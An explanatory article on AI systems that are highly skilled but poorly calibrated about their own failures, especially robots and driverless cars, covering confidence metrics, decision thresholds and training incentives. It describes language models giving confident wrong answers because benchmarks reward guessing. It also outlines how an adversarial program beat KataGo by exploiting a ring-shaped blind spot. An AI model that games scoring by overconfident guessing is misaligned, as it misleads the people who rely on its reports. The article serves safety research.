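# Highly skilled AI that misjudges its own limits: the safety concern for machines that act in the physical world

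## What does it mean for an AI to be highly skilled but a poor judge of itself?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a job very well and still give no warning before it does the job badly, because skill at a task is separate from the ability to tell when one is about to fail at it. The combination of high skill and poor self-assessment causes most concern where AI systems drive vehicles, control robots or run machinery, because a mistake there can injure someone before anybody can correct it.

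Much of the vocabulary comes from psychology, where researchers have long compared people's confidence with their performance. Psychologists call the wider ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking metacognition. Since about 2023, the idea has become more common in research on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed that research in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Some authors apply the term "metacognition" to any step in which a model revises its own output. The terms therefore need clear definitions before anyone can conclude much from the evidence.

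### Skill in a limited domain

Superhuman narrow capability means performing better than the best people in a limited domain, without necessarily being competent outside it. Computers have long been superhuman at arithmetic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also cites as examples the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape more accurately than the best scientists.

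Physical skill has come later and is closer to the human level. Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, plays at a professional level, a little short of superhuman. According to the company's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace won matches against seven of the eight professionals it faced between February and April 2026, including the woman then ranked 26th in the world. It lost every match to the eighth, a man whose best world ranking was 296th. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist whom Ace beat, guessed that it might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

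Superhuman skill "in a limited domain" doesn't imply skill outside it. Ace improved partly because its makers retrained it on shots from stronger and stronger opponents. Its wins are good evidence of how it plays singles matches against such players, but no evidence of what the arm would do if a child leaned over the table. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes AI abilities as "jagged" for this reason. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including metacognition, and proposes comparing a system with a sample of adults on each. A system could score above nearly everyone in one faculty and below the average adult in metacognition.

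### Three abilities that make up self-monitoring

Self-monitoring is a system's ability to detect when it is, or soon will be, wrong or beyond its competence, and to act on that. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, treats producing a correct answer and monitoring whether the answer is correct as separate capacities. Monitoring itself includes three abilities that people often confuse, though a system can have some without the others.

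A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate at every confidence level. For example, it completes 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) write this condition for a robot as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the robot's reported confidence and Y is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails.

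Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, whatever the absolute level. Papers that use psychology's terms call it metacognitive sensitivity. A system that gives 30% to every task it completes and 20% to every task it fails discriminates perfectly, even though those percentages don't match its actual success rates. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) points out that discrimination makes selective answering work, because a system can decline the doubtful questions and stay accurate on the rest.

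Stopping or deferring means declining to act, halting safely, or handing the decision to a person or another system. It is a separate ability because an accurate warning signal inside a system may not affect what the system does next, as Liu and colleagues report from experiments on language models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested a similar ability by asking three language models to sort sentences into two classes, such as positive and negative. In some runs, they told the models that one answer carried a high risk. A model that takes its own uncertainty into account should then require stronger evidence before giving the risky answer, and in most conditions the models did.

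Self-monitoring in this sense implies nothing about consciousness. It is a behaviour that an outsider can measure by collecting confidence figures and outcomes, or by counting how often a system stops before a failure. Burnell and colleagues define their faculties by what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. Servajean and Servajean likewise make no claim about whether the models have genuine metacognition or only imitate people who do. Some researchers hold that language models have no metacognition and only appear to have it because of patterns in their training data. Even if they are right, a robot that reliably stops before it drops its load is just as useful.

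A model's self-monitoring may also not be specific to that model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a model's estimate of difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. This suggests that a model has a general sense of which questions are hard but little knowledge of its own particular abilities. That general sense is still useful, but it would fail where a machine has unusual weaknesses, on tasks that look easy to everyone else.

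### Putting numbers on it

Overconfidence is the amount by which average predicted success exceeds actual success. Psychologists also use the word for ranking oneself too high against other people and for giving too narrow a range around an estimate, but it doesn't have those meanings here.

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the tasks into bins by confidence, putting everything from 90% to 100% together, for instance. Within each bin the evaluator takes the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of tasks in it:

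$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

N is the number of tasks, M is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of tasks in bin m; acc is the success rate in that bin and conf is the average confidence. A score of 0 is perfect. ECE can detect errors that cancel out in the overconfidence figure. Suppose a system is 60% confident on half its tasks and completes 80% of them, and is 80% confident on the other half and completes 60%. Its overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 0.20.

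The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the AI was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0.

Two hypothetical systems each attempt 100 tasks and complete 80. System A reports 80% confidence on every task. System B reports 99% confidence on each of the 80 tasks it completes and 95% on each of the 20 it fails.

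| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 98.2% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 18.2 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 or 0.20, depending on the bins |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which tasks will fail. System B ranks its successes above its failures in all 1,600 possible pairs but is badly overconfident. System B has two ECE values because ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 95% and 99% fall in the same bin, the gap is 18.2 points (98.2 minus 80). If they fall in separate bins, the weighted gaps add up to 19.8 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists this dependence among the flaws of ECE, along with the perfect score it gives a model that always outputs the overall success rate, as System A does.

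Which system is safer depends on what its operator knows. An operator who has seen System B's record can set a cut-off at 97% and send all 20 failing tasks to a person. No cut-off helps with System A, because any cut-off would send either every task or none. An operator who hasn't seen the record will take System B's 95% to mean one failure in twenty, when all of those tasks fail.

System B's fault is also easier to repair, at least in principle, by relabelling 99% as 100% and 95% as 0%. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove that relabelling scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Relabelling can therefore correct calibration without affecting discrimination. It cannot help System A, because it would only replace that system's single value with another.

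Martin-Maroto and colleagues also object that ECE treats a five-point gap the same at every confidence level, which matters for machines that rarely fail. When confidence is five points too high, failures are about a ninth more common than expected at 55% confidence and twice as common at 95%. Their alternative measures how many times larger a set of tasks would have to be for a calibrated system to produce the same failures at the same confidence. For System B the ratio is four, since a calibrated system at 95% confidence would need 400 tasks to produce 20 failures. They also show that a single failure at near-certain confidence can make this ratio arbitrarily large while ECE stays close to zero.

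AUROC has a different weakness when it is used to compare systems of unequal skill. Skill at the task determines how much information is available for judging one's answers, so AUROC can rise simply because a system has become better at the task. Psychologists correct for this in two-choice tasks. They measure skill by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the two kinds of item on the scale the subject uses to tell them apart. They then calculate meta-d′, the skill that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 means that the ratings used all the available information, and a lower ratio means that they left some of it unused. Servajean and Servajean found one comparison between two language models on different tasks in which AUROC favoured one model and this ratio favoured the other. However, the ratio suits open-ended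 tasks poorly, and recent work disputes whether it is fully independent of skill.

### When the confidence comes, and from where

A confidence figure also depends on when the evaluator asks for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for estimates before, during and after a programming task, using a second copy of the model that did the work. Before the task, the second copy could read the problem and the existing code but could not run or change anything. Its estimate at this stage, in-advance confidence, bears on whether to start. During the task, it gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, which bear on whether to stop. Afterwards, it saw the finished change and estimated whether the change was correct.

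If a machine reports its confidence only after it moves, the report comes too late to prevent damage from that movement, though it can still prompt an inspection or hold back the next attempt. Zollo and Zemel mainly use a robot's confidence before its first movement, arguing that early warning is most valuable when the stakes are high. They note that its average or lowest confidence over the whole trial could be used instead. The same robot can be judged differently depending on which measure is used.

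The other distinction is between the confidence a language model states and the confidence implied by its internal probabilities. A user can ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. An evaluator with access to the model's internal workings can also read confidence from its probabilities. The model builds its output from small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one, so a high probability on the tokens it picks is a kind of confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stated number and the internal one do not measure the same thing. Stated confidence can also depend on the scale used. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* cites an experiment in which changing the range from 0–100 to 0–20 altered how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because the models tended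 to give round numbers.

Robots can have internal probabilities too. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. Some VLAs encode each movement as tokens, one for each direction of motion and one for the gripper. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a single confidence figure. Training ties those probabilities to the next movement, but the operator wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. A robot could assign a high probability to every small motion while reaching for the wrong cup. Zollo and Zemel therefore treat the average as a stand-in for confidence in the task and check it against outcomes.

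Evaluators can also run a model several times and count how often its answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this measure as coarse, since its precision depends on the number of runs. Another option is to train a small separate program to predict errors from the model's internal activity. The warning then comes from the added program, and it is debatable whether the model is monitoring itself at all.

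### What counts as a physical role

A physical role is a job in which the system's outputs move a vehicle, robot or machine without a person approving each action. Servajean and Servajean distinguish AI that decides alone, AI that decides jointly with people, and AI that only advises. Their example of AI that decides alone is a car at Level 4 or 5 of the SAE driving-automation scale, which needs no human oversight. Such a car is in a physical role. A program that flags suspicious scans for a radiologist is not, however serious its errors. A software agent that deletes a company's files is not in a physical role either, because it doesn't move anything.

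A machine is in a physical role if it acts without a person approving each action, even if someone supervises it. A car that steers itself while a driver watches the road qualifies, because the driver does not approve each turn of the wheel. So does a warehouse robot with a stop button and someone standing next to it. Approving each action would often be impossible. Ace's vision system takes about 8.5 milliseconds to detect the ball, and no person could judge a stroke in the time that remains. At such speeds, a decision to stop has to come from the machine itself or from equipment built around it.

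## How could overconfidence in a skilled machine lead to physical harm?

A skilled machine can injure someone when it meets a situation it cannot handle, carries on with high confidence, and nobody steps in. The argument that such accidents are a serious risk has six premises:

1. People give the machine a physical role because it performs well.
2. The role brings conditions that the machine's training did not include.
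3. The machine does not detect that it is out of its depth.
4. It acts instead of stopping or deferring.
5. Nobody can undo the effects of the action.
6. People who have seen the machine excel are no longer watching closely enough to step in.

All six premises are empirical claims, which may hold for one machine and fail for another. A welding robot in a locked cage may never meet an unfamiliar object, and a robot that folds towels does little that its owner can't undo. Whether a machine acts depends partly on its estimate of success, so one that weighs risks correctly will still go ahead if that estimate is too high. Deciding how much harm a given benefit is worth is a value judgement. The accident happens only if all six premises hold, so a safeguard that makes any one of them false will prevent it.

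### Where the argument comes from

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out much of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as one of five research problems about accidents. They warned that in unfamiliar conditions, learning systems may perform badly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". Their running example was a fictional cleaning robot. If it had learned its job on factory floors, it might use chemicals that would do a lot of harm in an office. It might also try to wash a pet with soap the first time it met one. Some of them had seen speech recognition systems that learned from clean recordings give confident wrong answers on noisy ones. They also imagined an AI that overloads a power grid because it is confident, and wrong, that one region urgently needs more electricity.

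Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in new conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. They also explained why a built-in safety check might not be enough. If the check relies on a learned system, such as a vision system that detects whether the route is clear, the conditions that cause the error can also disable the check without any outward sign. The danger depends partly on how much time there is to recover. A person can have time to rescue a quadcopter that makes a mistake high in the air, but not one that makes a mistake close to the ground.

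*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test of this problem. A program learns to cross a grid of squares to a goal, using a bridge over a lake of lava. In the test, the bridge is one square higher or lower than it was in training. According to the paper, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, is insensitive to risk and usually handles such changes badly.

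A difference between training conditions and present ones is called distribution shift. According to *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022), a survey of the field, learning methods assume that the two are the same, and a robot performs worse when they aren't. Some difference is almost certain on public roads. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that removing the human driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, especially because the road is an open environment. They write that industry safety standards assume a person is supervising the vehicle and concentrate on hazards that engineers have already identified.

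The evidence is less settled on whether machines detect that they are in such conditions. Liu and colleagues cite systematic overconfidence as one sign that language models have weak metacognition, but results from text don't necessarily apply to robots. A robot can also be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose it reports 99% confidence on each of 1,000 tasks, of which 990 are familiar and 10 are not. It completes 985 of the familiar tasks and 5 of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate matches its 99% confidence, but its confidence on the unfamiliar tasks is 49 percentage points too high.

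A more recent version of the argument describes AI as smart but not wise. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) traces several failings of AI, including poor safety, to weak metacognition. One of its examples of human wisdom is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because she recognises that he knows more about a particular patient's history. She had to judge whether her usual methods suited the case, and Johnson and colleagues think current AI has only a rudimentary form of this ability.

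They divide this ability into three processes: seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and monitoring outcomes to stop a bad strategy before it leads to catastrophe. For safety, they expect that well-calibrated confidence would help an AI focus on the most likely risks, and that continual monitoring would help it recognise dangerous moments. Their examples of failure include a badly made surgical robot.

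Johnson and colleagues published the final version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, as an opinion article that reports no experiments of its own. They write mostly about language models and about social problems with no single right answer, which are quite different from steering a car. They also expect AI to remain a collaborative tool in the medium term rather than act autonomously. But driverless taxis already work without a person at the wheel. The argument would matter much less if machines in general remained collaborative tools, because few would then have a physical role.

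The forum essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* extends the worry to AI that is far more capable than people across domains, not just in one. In a discussion with readers, its author argues that people gain most theoretical knowledge by trying things and recording what happens. An AI that attempts something radically new would therefore have no existing knowledge to draw on, and could kill people by accident. One reader replied that mistakes would almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because such an AI could build accurate simulations from limited data and experiment inside them. The two disagree about how much anyone can learn without real-world trials. Amodei and colleagues thought that some real-world practice would probably always be necessary, since simulators can't capture many complex situations perfectly.

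Another reader predicted that people would treat each year without a disaster as evidence that none was coming, and would become less careful. The essayist agreed, but neither offered data. Cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises provide some indirect evidence. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites an analysis of early adopters of one such feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. That fits the idea that people stop watching a machine they trust, but the figure alone doesn't show that inattention caused the difference.

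### When should a machine act?

The arithmetic behind the argument is a standard calculation of expected value. Let b be the gain if an action succeeds, h the harm if it fails, and p the chance of success. Suppose for now that stopping has no cost and no benefit. Acting is then worthwhile only if the average gain exceeds the average harm:

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

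If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −99, the threshold is 99/(1 + 99), or 0.99. The machine doesn't have access to p, its true chance of success, so it can only compare its own estimate with the threshold. Suppose it estimates 0.995 when p is 0.90. It acts because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.5 (0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 99), but the actual result is an average loss of 9 (0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 99).

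The same error can be harmless where failures do little damage. In the table, the gain stays at 1 and the true chance of success stays at 0.90, while only the harm varies.

| Harm from a failure | Confidence needed to act | Average result of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −9 |
| 999 | 0.999 | −99 |

When a failure does no more harm than a success does good, a machine that puts its chance of success at 0.995 makes the right choice despite its overconfidence. This is one reason overconfidence is more worrying in a robot than in a program that suggests films. Overconfidence changes the decision only if it raises the estimate past the threshold for acting. If the threshold is 0.99, a machine that estimates 0.98 when its true chance is 0.90 is overconfident by eight points, but it still stops.

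High thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% sure that a machine fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. These trials are evidence only about the conditions tested. There are no trials for conditions that nobody foresaw, so the machine's own estimate of its chance of failure may be the only one available when it has to decide.

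### When a less accurate machine does less harm

A machine that can stop itself before a failure may cause less harm than a more accurate machine that can't. Suppose one robot fails in 1 of every 100 tasks and never gives a warning. A second robot would fail in 3 of every 100, but in 80% of those cases it stops before any harm occurs. That leaves 0.6 unhandled failures per 100 tasks (3 × 0.2), compared with 1 for the more accurate robot. The second robot has fewer unhandled failures than the first as long as it catches more than two thirds of its failures.

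Stopping has drawbacks too, and they can reverse this result. Stopping a task that would have succeeded loses the gain from that task. Stopping may also do damage or expose someone to danger. The next table shows the total score per 100 tasks, counting 1 for each success and −99 for each unhandled failure, as before.

| | Fails once, never stops | Would fail 3 times, stops in 80% of those cases |
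|---|---|---|
| Stops cost nothing, none are needless | 0 | +37.6 |
| Stops cost nothing, 40 are needless | 0 | −2.4 |
| Each stop costs 10, 2 are needless | 0 | −8.4 |
| Each stop costs 20, none are needless | 0 | −10.4 |

If stopping carries no penalty, the cautious robot falls behind only if it needlessly abandons more than 37 of the 97 tasks it would have completed. If each stop carries a penalty of 10, about a tenth of the harm from a failure, two needless stops are enough to put it behind. Above a penalty of about 16 per stop, it does worse even if every stop is justified.

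In some roles, stopping can itself be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues noted that suddenly ceasing to act "may be anything but passive" for a robot carrying a heavy box. A driverless car that stops in its lane may reduce its own risk but block an ambulance. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, counts this kind of stop as a safety problem even if nobody is hurt, along with cars that block junctions during a power cut.

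If stopping causes a loss of c, the rule for acting becomes p > (h − c)/(b + h). With a gain of 1, a harm of 99 and a loss from stopping of 50, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.49. The machine with a true chance of success of 0.90 is then right to act, even though its confidence is still too high. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI a bias toward inaction when an action risks harm. That suits a robot that can put down its tool and wait, but in a moving vehicle it could make matters worse. Amodei and colleagues discuss replacing "do nothing" with a fallback that designers already know to be safe, even if it does the job less well. For a car, that might mean slowing down and pulling over out of the way.

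### Does self-knowledge matter if total harm falls?

One objection to this concern is that skilled machines may cause less harm overall than the people they replace. If total harm is what counts, a machine that hurts fewer people is better, even if it misjudges its own limits. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND policy institute modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, driverless cars arrive in 2020 when they are only 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they modelled. But the cars would save far fewer lives if they stayed only 10% safer than people.

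The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin has made a similar case using data published by the driverless car company Waymo. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that American road deaths, more than 100 a day, are like losing a planeload of people daily. In a *New York Times* essay quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he likened the situation to a medical trial that doctors end early because the treatment works too well to withhold. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) describes a letter urging state and local governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment where the data support it. The letter also asks for standard federal reporting requirements so people can compare the safety of different companies' cars.

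Much of this objection is right. The rule for acting adds up gains and harms, so self-knowledge matters only through its effect on the total. If people now fail at a job 5 times in 100, and a machine fails once in 100 without warning, banning the machine for poor self-monitoring would mean four more failures in every 100 tasks. But this only justifies replacing the people with the machine. A version of the same machine that stopped before most of its failures would hurt even fewer people, provided its stops were safe and rarely unnecessary.

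The comparison with a medical trial is also imperfect, because a trial gives evidence about one treatment in patients like those who took part, whereas companies keep changing a driving system and sending it to new places after measuring its record. Koopman argues that every software update, equipment change and expansion of the operating area can make past data less predictive of future safety. A low accident rate is therefore strongest as evidence about the conditions in which it was measured. Self-monitoring matters most outside those conditions, where there is no record to rely on.

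A low death total may not be due to the machine's skill. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics*, Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. These same cars would be safer with a person driving, but the comparison with ordinary traffic hides this because many older cars lack the braking system.

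Who gets hurt also matters. Koopman treats lower total harm as a minimum requirement and uses a deliberately extreme example to show why he wants more. In it, annual US road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, even with 30,000 lives saved. Poor self-monitoring could produce a milder version of this pattern, because unnoticed failures would mainly harm people in situations that the training data covered poorly, such as road workers or wheelchair users.

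Kalra also thought the totals were not enough to decide the matter. She warned that a crash caused by even a relatively safe driverless car could provoke a backlash that halted the industry, and that this might lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably after they became better than the average driver but before they were nearly perfect.

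## Why can skill grow without knowledge of its limits?

A machine can get better at a task without getting better at noticing when it is about to fail, because developers usually train and test it only on the task. This can happen in several ways, some best documented in language models and others in robots. The clearest example is a Go program that was far stronger than any person but still lost to a trick that people can learn.

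### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why models keep producing confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Under this scoring, even a random date does better on average than "I don't know", because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

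They prove that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best policy, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They also checked ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

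| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

Ranking models by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. Such rankings affect which models and training methods developers choose, so they can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on the test itself.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

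$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. This condition is the earlier rule for when a machine should act, with a gain of 1 and a harm of t/(1 − t). The table shows the average score for answering at four levels of p.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
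| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

The best policy is to answer all four questions when there is no penalty, only the two with the highest chances when the penalty is 3, and only the last when it is 9. On SimpleQA, if the two models gave the same answers as before, gpt-5-thinking-mini would move ahead once the penalty for each wrong answer exceeded about 0.04 points.

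A penalty for wrong answers only helps if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to each model and stated the scoring rule with every question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Bad incentives in past tests may help explain this overconfidence, but stating the scoring rule did not remove it.

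The same experiment shows how ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, can lead a developer to reject a safeguard. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but lowered GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

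Stating a threshold is a limited remedy, because people rarely give one when they ask a question in real life. The incentive problem also arises outside text. If a robot's test counts a safe stop and a broken cup as equal failures, developers who select for the highest score will favour robots that always attempt the task.

### What later training does to calibration

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and further training then makes it follow instructions and give helpful answers. The first stage tends to produce good calibration on its own because it rewards the model for assigning high probability to the text that comes next. If the model gives too much probability to some group of outputs, scaling down the probability of that group would improve its score, so training tends to remove the error.

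The second stage can undo this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which later training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. It also cites OpenAI's findings, so the two papers may rest partly on the same evidence.

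One suspected cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this method rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. The conversational format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an experiment in which models were much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This bias is a particular problem for a system that has to check its own work.

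However, worse calibration in this sense is not always bad. A model that closely matches the statistics of its training text will produce plausible errors about facts it has rarely seen. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training that replaces those guesses with "I don't know" makes the model more reliable, even though it then matches the text less closely. This training can also reduce errors that the model picked up from people, such as conspiracy theories.

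The harm comes when later training raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy and nobody measures the difference. As with System B, relabelling can repair much of the damage if the model still ranks its answers well. Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training.

### Copying movements without learning outcomes

Many robots learn by imitation, which teaches them what movement comes next but not whether the attempt will work. A person performs a task, often by remote control, and a model learns to reproduce the person's movements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning. For models that output probabilities, training minimises the following quantity, added up over all the steps in the demonstrations:

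$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)$$

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t, g is its instruction, and a_t is the movement the person made. The model, π, assigns a probability to that movement. The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded, so high confidence means only that a person in the same position would probably have moved the same way.

Small errors can add up over a long task. Suppose each movement has a 99.9% chance of being good enough, errors are independent, and the robot can't recover from an error. Its chance of completing a task of 500 movements is then about 61% (0.999^500). The robot could be perfectly calibrated about each movement and still fail almost four tasks in ten. In practice, one error also makes others more likely. *Physical AI* gives the example of a misaligned grasp, which can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered.

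Training data often makes the problem worse because it contains only successes. *InFeR* (2025), which studies robots that navigate by camera, notes that this is typical of imitation data and that the resulting systems give no sign that they are about to fail. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a related fault in a component that predicts how a scene will change as the robot moves. When developers train this component only on expert demonstrations, it represents failed states as similar to successful ones, so the robot can appear to be on course after it has made a mistake.

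Imitation can still be an effective way to learn a skill. *Physical AI* reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that competing reinforcement learning methods could not. It attributes failures to gaps in the data and to training choices rather than to learning from examples. Experts can fill some of those gaps by correcting the robot in situations that its own actions lead to. These corrections should make failures rarer, but the robot needs some other signal, such as a record of which attempts succeeded, to predict the failures that remain.

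### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

A robot that has learned from its successes and failures can still be badly overconfident in new conditions, because training adjusts a model's confidence only for cases in its data. For other cases, its confidence depends on how the pattern it learned happens to extend to them.

Imagine a gripper that has practised on objects between 2 and 8 centimetres wide. Narrow ones tend to slip and wide ones tend to hold, so it learns to estimate its chance of success from the width w, in centimetres, as:

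$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-4)}}$$

This formula gives 12% for an object 2 centimetres wide, 50% at 4 centimetres and 98% at 8. Suppose these figures all match the practice results. For an object 20 centimetres wide, the same formula gives 99.99999%, but if the gripper opens only 10 centimetres, the true chance of success is zero. Nothing in the practice data lowered the system's confidence, and the pattern it learned raised it.

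Real models are far more complicated, and some do show signs of trouble in new conditions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) warns that unexpected changes in a scene can make imitation-trained robots behave erratically or unsafely. It proposes a warning system that measures how unfamiliar the scene is and how widely the robot's possible next movements vary. Wide variation can mean that the robot has no clear way to proceed, but measuring variation would miss a robot that settles firmly on one wrong movement.

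Game-playing programs help isolate the problem of unfamiliar cases. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it didn't learn to copy people or please them. Its training also included forecasting whether it would win, so it should have been well placed to judge its own chances.

### How a Go program lost while forecasting victory

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. When a player fills the last empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones, that group comes off the board. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations before it plays. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players in 2022.

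In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal settings. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. The researchers then added a simple rule to prevent such early passes, and that attacker lost all 1,000 games.

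The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, but was weak enough at ordinary Go to lose to human amateurs.

The attacker exploits groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker places a small group and gets KataGo to surround that group with a large closed loop, which the attacker also surrounds from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save, and the attacker wins the game by capturing the whole loop at once.

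In a discussion of the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author noted that the program could solve similar problems when there was no large ring but consistently failed when there was one. The author has suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which doesn't extend to large groups. Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it, and found that a few parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions.

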